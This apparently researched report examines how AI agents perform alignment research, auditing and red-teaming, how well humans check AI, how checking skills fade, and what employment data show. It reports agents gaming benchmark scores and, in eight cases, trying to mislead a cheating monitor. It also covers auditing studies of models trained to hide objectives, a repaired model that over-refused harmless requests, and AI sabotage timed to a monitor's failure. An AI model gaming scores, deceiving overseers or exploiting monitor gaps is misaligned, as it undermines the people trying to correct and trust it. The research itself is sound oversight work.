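|---|---|---|
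| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
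| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The comparison favored the agents. The researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per failure and learned from each one. Picking the best of many noisy scores also overstates how well the winning method works. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical error of three percentage points, the best score would be about eight points too high through luck alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* likewise describes the result more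 as evidence for a workflow in which people refine the methods that Claude finds than as a direct comparison.

The experiment therefore shows that a search that uses few resources and gets feedback beats an expert's first guess, but not that the agents would beat an expert given the same two days, computer and feedback. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than their 28 experts.

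The difference in cost, however, is so large that the unfairness hardly matters. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $128, not counting the hardware on which they trained the models, while one researcher working for eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200. If Restrepo is right that computing costs will limit what people can charge for work a machine can do, the limit for this kind of search is already very low.

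#### Did human ideas help the agents?

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could help by suggesting research directions to the agents. They started 30 new runs from the 30 human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and try to improve it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two sets of runs reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

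This counts against the hope that experts will stay valuable by supplying ideas while AI carries them out. But Chen and colleagues point out that they did not test whether human ideas help at all, because every agent had already read a survey of published research. In one run on sycophancy without the survey, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap instead of 29.4 percent. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that the agents depended on published research, even though they didn't need a researcher to give them another idea.

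#### What the benchmarks could and could not catch

The experiment measured success by benchmark throughout. Chen and colleagues chose the task partly because measurable alignment work is the easiest kind to hand over. People had selected the benchmarks, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate before accepting it. This preparation mattered because agents that had only one benchmark to improve on found methods that did not carry over to other tests.

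When the agents had several benchmarks, the improvements did carry over. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In open-ended conversations with an AI auditor, the improved models behaved better than the originals in almost every comparison. These are good tests of whether a fix is real, although beating an untrained model is fairly easy.

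The check on general abilities was weaker. After training with the reported methods, the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The automated check passed them all because it had too few test questions to detect a fall smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues report this in an appendix. A company that relied on this check would not have known that its model had become worse at following instructions.

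AI also did most of the checking for cheating. One monitor running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the agents' code before each training run, and another looked for cheating afterwards. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 percent), none of which was among the winning methods. In most cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer. The true rate of cheating could be higher, since the monitor ran on the same model as the agents and may have had the same blind spots.

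An earlier experiment gives reason for caution about results like these. Researchers tried to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher, a setup meant to resemble people supervising an AI smarter than they are. The score was zero if the strong model did no better than its teacher and 100 percent if it reached its full ability. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two people reached 23 percent in seven days, while AI agents reached 97 percent after five more days and a total of 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results did not carry over to production.

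Chen and colleagues did try their approach on a more advanced model, having Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, while the released version scored 72 percent. The winning method used about 2,400 training examples, whereas Llama 2-Chat, an open model from 2023, was trained with more than 1.4 million human comparisons between answers. These results are weak evidence that rating work is ending, because the human comparisons covered much more than ten failures, and Sonnet 5 had spent the 60 hours working to improve its results on the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

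*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) gives a small example of how a good overall score can hide a failure. Skye and Eam took a version of the open model Gemma 4 12B that someone had stripped of its safety training, and gave GPT-6.1 Sol 12 hours to repair it. They then tested the repaired model on questions that GPT-6.1 Sol could not use while working, and had another model grade each response three times. The grader judged that the stripped model had helped with a harmful request in 470 of 663 verdicts, and that the repaired model had done so in one. The repaired model's combined score was 93, well above the 80 of Google's official release. But it was judged to have refused harmless requests in 25 of 348 verdicts, compared with none for the stripped model. That is an increase of seven percentage points, and Skye and Eam had set a limit of five. The method had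 met this limit on the questions used during development. The study had no human comparison group, but people had decided that refusing harmless requests should count against the model and how large an increase was acceptable.

### Auditing

To researchers, auditing a model means looking for unwanted behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. Researchers test auditors with auditing games, in which they plant flaws in a model for the auditors to find.

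In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had four teams of people look for a hidden objective in a language model. Three teams found it. The fourth, which did not, could only talk to the model, while the others could also study its internals and training data. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later gave the same problem to an AI investigator in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. It found the objective in 13 percent of single runs, and combining the findings of many runs raised this to 42 percent. People did better in 2025, but this was one flaw in one model, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

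Running a weak auditor many times only helps if someone can recognise the right answer. If each run succeeds independently 13 percent of the time, ten runs will include at least one correct answer about 75 percent of the time, but they will also produce many wrong ones. An AI investigator that produces theories easily therefore creates some demand for judging them, although another AI can do the judging, as one did when Bricken and colleagues combined their runs.

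Later research has mostly compared automated auditors with each other. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The models do not disclose these behaviours when asked directly. An AI investigator then examined them with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that used other models to write a wide variety of questions for the model being investigated.

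The investigator's success depended heavily on how the models had learned to misbehave. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. Training the models more thoroughly not to confess also made auditing harder. A success rate on one set of planted flaws is therefore a poor guide to how often an auditor, human or automated, would find a flaw that arose by accident.

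#### What people still do in an automated audit

Petri, an auditing system from 2025, is an example of how people and AI models now divide the work. A person describes a behaviour to look for. An auditor model then invents a situation in which the behaviour might occur, plays the user, simulates any tools that the tested model tries to use, and keeps the conversation going over many turns. Another model grades the transcript.

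When Chen and colleagues used Petri to check their results, they wrote one set of instructions and one grading scale for each failure. On the jailbreak scale, a clear refusal scored 1 and concrete help with a harmful request scored 8 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the auditing and the grading. Looking for more behaviours would take more human work, but running more conversations would not.

Automated auditors also have gaps that come from their training. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests AI agents against realistic cases of deliberate misuse, reports that existing auditors either refuse to play a malicious user or fail to get harmful results from the agent. A developer that trusted them would underestimate the risk. For a while, this left work for human red-teamers, who can play malicious users, but *ANCHOR* also introduces an automated auditor that will do so.

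For a time, Anthropic reviewed a representative sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the document that sets out how Claude should behave. It stopped doing this routinely because the review found nothing that existing processes weren't already catching. That is sensible if the data were clean, but the review may have missed problems, since it was limited to inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect. Planting known flaws in the data and checking whether the review finds them would help show which is the case. Anthropic has run tests of this kind on its wider alignment assessment, though less extensively than it had planned.

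### Does a person with an AI do better than the AI alone?

A person and an AI are complementary in a strong sense if together they do better than either does alone. Suppose a reviewer finds 60 percent of errors unaided and 80 percent with an AI assistant, and the assistant finds 85 percent by itself. The assistant helps the reviewer, but the pair is not complementary in this sense because it finds fewer errors than the assistant alone.

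Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied this test to 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent.

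Across the data, as in the two examples, teams tended to gain when people started out better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. Teams also did worse at making decisions than at creating things. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so their AI systems are long out of date, but the pattern doesn't favour human checkers now that AI is better than people at many tasks.

A more accurate AI is harder for a reviewer to help because it leaves fewer mistakes to correct. Suppose a reviewer is right about 70 percent of yes-or-no questions and makes mistakes independently of the AI. When the two disagree, the reviewer has to decide whether to overrule the AI. Even if the reviewer overrules it every time it is wrong and they are right, accuracy improves only if these corrections outnumber the reviewer's mistaken objections.

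| AI's accuracy | AI errors the reviewer could correct, per 100 questions | Correct answers the reviewer would object to, per 100 questions | Largest share of mistaken objections the reviewer can act on without making things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| 80% | 14 | 24 | 58% |
| 90% | 7 | 27 | 26% |
| 98% | 1.4 | 29.4 | 5% |

The reviewer can act on every objection without doing harm when the AI is right 70 percent of the time. When the AI is right 98 percent of the time, the reviewer must hold back 19 of every 20 mistaken objections, while still acting on all the good ones, to avoid doing harm. Few people can tell their mistaken objections from their good ones that reliably. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from useful to harmful because the AI gets better.

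#### Choosing which cases people see

One way to avoid this problem is to have people judge only the cases where the AI is unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested this on the task of checking whether AI-written statements are true. Using the AI's verdict when it was confident and the person's verdict when it wasn't was more accurate than using either alone. AI assistance improved people's accuracy further, but they relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence. So people can pass the strong test when they evaluate AI, at least when the AI's confidence is often a good guide to its accuracy.

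The number of cases people have to review depends on how well the AI identifies the ones it is likely to get wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, answering 72.8 and 72.5 percent of the questions correctly. To reach a reliability of 76 percent with human help, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2 percent of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6 percent reviewed. A hospital that chose Sonnet 5 would therefore need 96 fewer reviews for every 1,000 cases.

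Both shares seem high for such a modest target. If reviewers were always right, checking a random 13 percent of Sonnet 5's cases would be enough on average. Part of the difference is a safety margin, because Chatrath and colleagues require statistical evidence, from a separate set of cases, that the system meets the target. The systems may also not be very good at detecting their own errors. If so, AI developers could reduce the demand for human review by improving this ability, without making their systems more accurate.

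Chatrath and colleagues' method can calculate the effect of human review by replaying stored answers under different rules for when to call in a person. It is therefore better at showing how many cases an organisation should send to clinicians than how real clinicians would handle those cases when busy.

#### Merging lists and making decisions

Neither Anthropic's red-teaming comparison nor Chen and colleagues' study had a group in which people worked with the AI from start to finish. The closest were the runs that began from human ideas. Those did no better than the agents alone, so they are not evidence of complementarity by the strong test.

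Human help looks more useful in red-teaming, because testers' findings can be added together. If Anvil finds 36 kinds of strategy and people find another 18, the developer has 54 to defend against. A poor human suggestion wastes some time but doesn't cancel any of Anvil's findings. But there can be only one verdict on whether an agent may delete a folder, so each time a human approver wrongly overrules the AI, the result is worse than if nobody had checked. The same person could therefore be worth hiring to search for weaknesses but not to approve an AI's decisions.

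## Whether people keep the skill to check AI

Human checking can complement AI only as long as some people are good at it. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that there may be fewer such people as AI takes over the junior work in which they gain experience. A programmer who has debugged thousands of functions often notices quickly when one is wrong, but someone who has only approved AI-written functions may not.

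*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* explains two versions of this problem that the medical literature has named. People who check AI today are at risk of deskilling, which means losing an ability they already have. Their successors are at risk of never-skilling, which means failing to develop the ability because AI does the work they would have learned from.

### A better checker gives people less reason to stay skilled

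*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation where people and an automated checker look for the same errors. Li Gan, an economist, introduced the oversight residual, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research. They study verification capacity, which is people's ability to detect a given kind of error without the automated checker.

The organisation sometimes has to do without the checker, because the service goes down or the work has changed too much for the checker to cover. It can prepare by leaving some routine work to people, which is slow, or by training them. In the main example, the organisation bears the full cost of every missed error, so it has no selfish reason to neglect its staff's skills.

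In the model, evidence from different sources adds up:

d′² = baseline + human skill + automated checker

d′ measures how different faulty and sound work look to the person judging it. Its baseline value reflects what people can see without special training. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 percent of sound work, it detects a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

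Suppose the baseline is 0.25 and the staff have 2 units of skill. With no checker, one more unit of skill would raise the share of errors the organisation detects from 44 to 56 percent. With a weak checker worth 2.25 units, it would raise detection from 68 to 76 percent. With a strong checker worth 16 units, detection is already 99.6 percent, and the extra unit would add only 0.1 percentage points. A better checker therefore makes skill nearly worthless except during an outage, when it is as useful as ever. An organisation that compares costs and benefits will keep less skill as a result.

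Gan and Gan calculate what happens when the checker fails after a long period of working well:

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | After 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
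| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker, the staff do a little training but no routine practice. When the checker fails, they are not much better than untrained people, who would detect 12.6 percent of errors. The organisation starts rebuilding their skills at once, and within ten periods the gap between the top and bottom rows shrinks from 53 percentage points to 6.

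The strong checker is still better on average. Over a long period that includes outages, the organisation misses 8.8 percent of errors with it and 15.0 percent with the weak one. During outages alone, the organisation misses 41.3 percent with the strong checker and 23.0 percent with the weak one. These averages assume that errors are equally common at all times. But an AI system trying to get sabotage past its overseers would choose the moment when the checker has just failed, a possibility that Gan and Gan mention but do not model.

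These figures come from assumptions rather than measurements, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. Gan and Gan assume that people lose 15 percent of their skill per period, without specifying how long a period is, and that the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time.

Skill and the checker become complements instead of substitutes when the organisation tolerates very few false alarms (fewer than about 2.3 percent) and detects fewer than half of the errors. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, raising d′² from 1 to 2 increases detection by 8.9 percentage points, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds another 9.5. Each piece of evidence is then worth more when combined with other evidence, because no single piece is enough to justify raising an alarm. But once the checker and the baseline evidence are together enough to detect half of the errors, improving the checker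 further always reduces the investment in skill.

Human skill and tools for checking AI can also be complements if each makes the other's evidence more useful. A tool that displays unusual patterns inside a model without interpreting them might be useless to a novice but very useful to an expert. Organisations can test for this by measuring whether the tool helps their more skilled staff more than their less skilled staff.

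### Why a promise to retrain is not enough

An organisation might let its staff's skills lapse and plan to retrain them if the checker fails. But training takes time, and the remaining skill keeps fading in the meantime. Suppose the organisation needs 1 unit of skill to meet its target, staff lose 10 percent of their skill per period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. If the organisation has exactly 1 unit when the checker fails, it has 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 units in the next three periods and misses its target in all of them. To still have 1 unit in the third period, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372 units.

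In general, the starting skill has to be

required skill / (share that survives each period)^(L − 1)

where L is the number of periods before training helps. The reserve grows quickly with the delay. If training took 12 periods instead of four, the organisation would need to start with about 3.2 units. It needs less if trainees are already on their way, if it can hire experts quickly, or if checking by hand during the outage keeps people in practice.

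The organisation also has alternatives to keeping people in reserve. It could keep a second automated checker, although that helps only if the two do not fail together. It could also pause the work until the first checker is back, or tolerate more false alarms for a while. In the model, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent raises detection in the worst case above from 21.5 to 50.6 percent without any extra skill. A company that can safely switch off its AI agents when the checker fails may need no human reserve.

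### Doctors who worked with AI

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. The centres used the system only on some days, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after.

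The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The detection rate with AI switched on was only 25.3 percent, lower than the rate before AI, which also suggests a change in patients, although this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but did not have a control group of centres without AI.

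Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience and are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made them less motivated and less focused when it was off. An organisation might be able to restore attention much faster than skill.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2 percent after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors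 improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while using AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate after stopping was about the same as before they used AI, so AI had no lasting effect on their skill.

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. Their result for experienced doctors is also too imprecise to rule out a fall of about five percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish one.

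### Pilots who worked with autopilots

Airlines have relied on automation for much longer. In a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, which Gan and Gan cite, pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the cognitive skills needed for manual flight. Checking an AI system's work is mostly cognitive, so it probably resembles the flying skills that declined more.

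Long experience does not seem to keep a skill from fading. In a 2016 study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann, recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well pilots flew a precise approach by hand. Pilots who choose to fly by hand more often may be more able to begin with, so the study does not prove that practice was the cause. Still, it suggests that a company shouldn't assume that 20 years of experience alone prepares someone to take over from an AI checker at short notice.

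### People who learn with AI

Randomised experiments have tested for never-skilling. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software engineers, mostly junior and all regular Python users, learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. They completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz. According to The Decoder, those with AI scored around 50 percent on the quiz, compared with around 65 percent for those without it. The group with AI finished the tasks in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

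The gap was largest on questions about debugging, as the blog Engineer's Codex notes, which is worrying for oversight because debugging is the part of programming closest to checking. But the experiment covered only one library and one assistant, built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It measured how much people learned in less than half an hour, which may not predict how skilled they would be after two years in a job.

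How people used the assistant seems to matter. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 percent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. But the engineers chose how to use it, so the first group may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

Experiments in which researchers decided who practised provide stronger evidence on this point. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two. In one, about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics, some with a basic GPT-4 tutor. Access to the tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. In the other, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation, a very large effect.

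The same contrast appears in manual skills. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees practised stitching kidney tissue with a robot while an AI system showed them the path an expert's movements would follow. They still outperformed a control group when they worked without the guidance. AI apparently does little harm to learning, and may help it, if the learner still has to do the task. For example, a junior reviewer could judge a piece of code before seeing the AI's verdict.

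Employees under time pressure may not choose to work that way. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

### The evaluator pipeline

If juniors learn to judge work by doing it, then hiring fewer juniors today will mean fewer senior evaluators later. Gan models this with two equations. The first describes the number of senior evaluators:

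seniors next year = (1 − share who leave) × seniors this year + juniors hired L years ago who reach seniority

The second describes how skilled each of them is:

skill next year = (1 − share forgotten) × skill this year + what people learn from the execution work they do themselves

The delay L makes the problem easy to overlook. Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior evaluators, and each year 3.3 percent leave and 33 juniors become senior. In 2022, AI starts doing the simple work and firms hire half as many juniors. If it takes ten years to become senior, there are still 1,000 senior evaluators in 2032. Their number then falls to about 750 in 2053 and eventually approaches 500. Gan considers delays of six, ten and 15 years, which put the start of the decline in 2028, 2032 or 2037.

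Gan's prediction remains untested because the affected juniors have not yet had time to become senior. Entry-level employment has fallen in some occupations exposed to AI, but this is not strong evidence for the model, which assumes rather than shows that AI reduces junior practice. A later fall in the number of seniors would not be strong evidence either, because any theory in which juniors become seniors predicts one. The model's distinctive prediction is that each senior evaluator will also be less skilled, because they will have done less of the work themselves.

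A shortage of human checkers in the 2030s will do harm only if organisations still depend on them, and AI may have taken over most of the checking by then. But red-teaming is such a young field that it may take only two or three years to become senior in it, so a shortage of senior red-teamers could appear much sooner.

Firms have little reason to solve the problem alone. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) assumes that skills people learn at work are useful throughout an industry. If so, a firm that keeps junior tasks for people pays for training that also benefits its competitors, so each firm automates more than would be best for everyone.

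In the model by Afrouzi and colleagues, the same economy can end up in either of two stable states. In one, skilled managers use cheap AI to create new kinds of work, which gives juniors more to learn from and produces more skilled managers. In the other, which they call a human-capital trap, AI takes over all entry-level work and on-the-job learning stops. Taxing AI itself could backfire, because it would also discourage the creation of new work. The best policy in the model is to tax profits from automating existing tasks and to subsidize creating and maintaining new ones at the same rate. This result is theoretical and does not show which state today's economy is heading for.

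### Practice minimums, simulation and unaided tests

Some regulators already require people to stay in practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. To fly, airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

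The same rule would be more expensive for people who check AI. Reactor operators meet it by working shifts that someone has to work anyway. If a company made its code reviewers work without AI for 56 hours a quarter, they would spend about 11 percent of their time on checks that software could do faster. For 100 reviewers, that equals 11 full-time jobs. A practice minimum would therefore create paid human work even where people add nothing to the everyday result, and the company would be paying to keep their skills in case it needed them.

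Gan and Gan estimate the cost of such insurance by requiring the organisation in their model to be able to detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. With the weak and medium checkers, this requirement adds no cost, because the organisation already keeps enough skill. With the strong checker, it adds about 15 percent to the total cost of maintaining skill and missing errors. An organisation that bears only 30 percent of the damage from its errors would keep less skill to begin with, so its extra cost would be nearly twice as large, and it would have the most to gain from avoiding the rule.

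A requirement also achieves little if nobody measures whether people follow it. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator could not determine how often pilots did so.

Simulation can replace some of the lost practice. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills. The full variety of real work is harder to simulate, and a simulator that trains people to check AI would need new exercises whenever the models started making different mistakes.

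Regular tests without AI would show whether any of this is working. An organisation can plant known errors in work it has verified by other means, mix in sound work, and count the errors people catch and the false alarms they raise. These tests need to be large. If people catch half the errors in a test of 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 31 to 69 percent, assuming a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Even a test of that size would take 33 hours at ten minutes per case. It could reveal that staff fall far short of a 90 percent target, but not a slow decline from one test to the next. The tests also cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

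Ordinary work samples can't replace such tests, because two people can produce the same output with AI and differ greatly in what they can do without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) makes this point about competitive programmers. Yao followed 10,419 of them from 2018 to 2025 and compared their records on an open practice website with the entry lists of two supervised contests that prohibit AI. The patterns suggest that the contests' qualification rounds admit people who use AI alongside their own practice and exclude people who use it instead of practising. An employer that wants people who can check AI could also hire through a supervised test that prohibits AI. EU law requires competent people to oversee high-risk AI systems but does not require a test of this kind.

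## What employment and pay data show

If AI is already making human judgment more valuable, employers should be hiring more people for jobs that consist mainly of judging, or paying those workers more. Gan, who introduced the oversight residual, looked for this in US employment data up to May 2025. Most of the figures on people who rate and test AI systems come from the companies that hire them.

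### Execution and evaluation jobs since 2012

A language model rated 19,265 task descriptions for Gan without seeing the job titles. It scored each task from 0 to 100, with higher scores for execution and lower ones for evaluation. An occupation's execution share is the average score of its tasks, with core tasks counting double. The average execution share for white-collar occupations is 62 percent.

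On the 200 tasks that four human coders also scored, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the coders' average. The coders often disagreed. One coder's scores averaged 56 and another's averaged 74, and two coders typically differed by 24 points on the same task. Even perfect scores would have a correlation of only about 0.89 with the coders' average, because that average is noisy. The score for a single task is therefore unreliable, but much of the noise should cancel out across the roughly two dozen tasks in an occupation.

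Gan then compared the scores with employment in 323 groups of white-collar occupations. The table shows how much more slowly employment grew in occupations with a higher execution share, and in those with more exposure to GPT-4 according to an early-2023 measure by Eloundou and colleagues. The estimates in each column control for the other measure and for how routine the work is.

| Period | Slower growth per year for 10 points more execution | Slower growth per year for 10 points more AI exposure |
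|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 1.05 percentage points | 0.45 percentage points |
| 2016–2019 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| 2019–2022 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 2022–2025 | 1.16 | 0.89 |

Execution-heavy occupations were already growing more slowly than others a decade before ChatGPT, and Gan found no break in that trend after 2022. But the test could reliably detect only a change of about 0.9 percentage points a year or more, which is nearly as large as the growth gap itself. The gap between more and less exposed occupations was wider after 2022 than in the three years before, which included the pandemic, but it was not significantly wider than in 2016–2019.

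Between 2019 and 2025, occupations with 10 points more execution grew by about 7 percent less. Among occupations in the same field, the difference was only about 1.4 percent and could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap is therefore between broad fields, such as office support compared with health care and management, which also differ in licensing, offshoring and long-term demand.

To get around this problem, Gan compared the same occupation across industries. If AI was responsible, execution-heavy occupations should have shrunk most in industries where many firms already used AI in 2017. One estimate for 2022–2025 shows this pattern. However, the estimate for 2016–2019 is about as large, though too imprecise to count as an effect. The pattern also disappears after accounting for how widely firms used specialised software. A comparison of 198 narrower industries shows no such pattern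 for 2022–2025.

When occupations are grouped by execution share and by how much people used Anthropic's models for their tasks, average employment fell between 2022 and 2025 only in the group that was high on both, by 4.6 percent. It grew by between 3.4 and 6.9 percent in the other three groups. This is the result that looks most like an effect of AI, but the usage data begin in December 2024, so changes in employment may have affected usage as well as the reverse. Gan also found no clear evidence that execution and AI use together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

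Average pay rose slightly faster in execution-heavy occupations, by about 1 percent over six years for every 10 points of execution. Pay and employment moved in opposite directions, as they did for Autor and Thompson's accounting clerks. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone got a raise, since the average also rises when the lowest-paid workers leave.

These findings don't settle whether human checking is a complement to AI. If it is, execution-heavy work should grow more slowly, but causes already present in 2012 could also explain slower growth. The trend did not break after 2022, which is some evidence against a very large effect by 2025, but not against a moderate one. Evaluation in these data mostly means tasks such as assessing an insurance application or diagnosing a patient, so an occupation can be full of evaluation work without anyone in it checking an AI system.

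### Young workers in exposed occupations

Employers may respond to AI by hiring fewer juniors long before they dismiss experienced staff. Gan tested for this by comparing people aged 22 to 30 with people aged 35 to 64 in a household survey. If AI replaces execution work and juniors do more of that work, young people's employment should have fallen most in execution-heavy occupations after 2022. Gan found no such effect, and the test could detect a difference of about 0.8 percentage points.

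However, the survey is a poor way to detect a fall in hiring. The outcome measured was whether people in the labour force had a job, and about 98 percent of them did. A graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer, so the test misses the people most likely to be affected.

Payroll records suggest a substantial effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), whose results Gan summarises, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to other jobs after late 2022. If young people's employment in other jobs had grown by 5 percent, for example, it would have fallen by about 12 percent in the exposed occupations. Pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than to get help with them.

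Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found a similar pattern within firms, using the résumés of about 65 million US workers. They identified firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their work. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms, mostly because they slowed hiring rather than let people go. The trend in senior employment did not change.

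Remote work may explain part of this. Lambert and Schindler (2026) note that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely ones that people can do from home. When they included both kinds of exposure in the same analysis of hiring, the apparent effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero, while the effect of remote work remained. One possible reason is that firms have become less willing to train juniors they rarely meet. Gan's comparisons of exposed occupations after 2022 do not control for remote work. Gan did test another suggested explanation, that exposed jobs are concentrated in industries hurt by high interest rates, and found that it made little difference.

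If AI were taking over execution and leaving judgment to experienced people, we would expect junior employment to fall while senior employment stayed stable, as it has in these studies. But the studies sort jobs and firms by exposure to AI or adoption of it, not by how much evaluation people do. A firm that expected to need fewer people of every kind would also start by hiring fewer juniors, because that is easier than firing seniors. If AI is causing the decline in junior employment, that decline would also reduce the supply of future evaluators.

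### How many people rate AI for a living

The employment survey that Gan uses for occupations excludes the self-employed, so it misses most people who rate AI answers through online platforms. The best available figures on them come from Mercor, a company founded in 2023 that supplies AI developers with experts. When it raised funding in October 2025, Mercor was paying more than 30,000 contractors an average of $85 an hour, or over $1.5 million a day in total, according to Data Phoenix.

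Those numbers imply that most contractors worked very little. At $85 an hour, $1.5 million a day pays for about 124,000 hours a week, or four hours per contractor. Together, the 30,000 contractors worked as many hours as roughly 3,000 full-time employees. A contractor earned $50 a day on average, or about $18,000 over a full year, whereas someone working full-time at the average rate would earn about $170,000.

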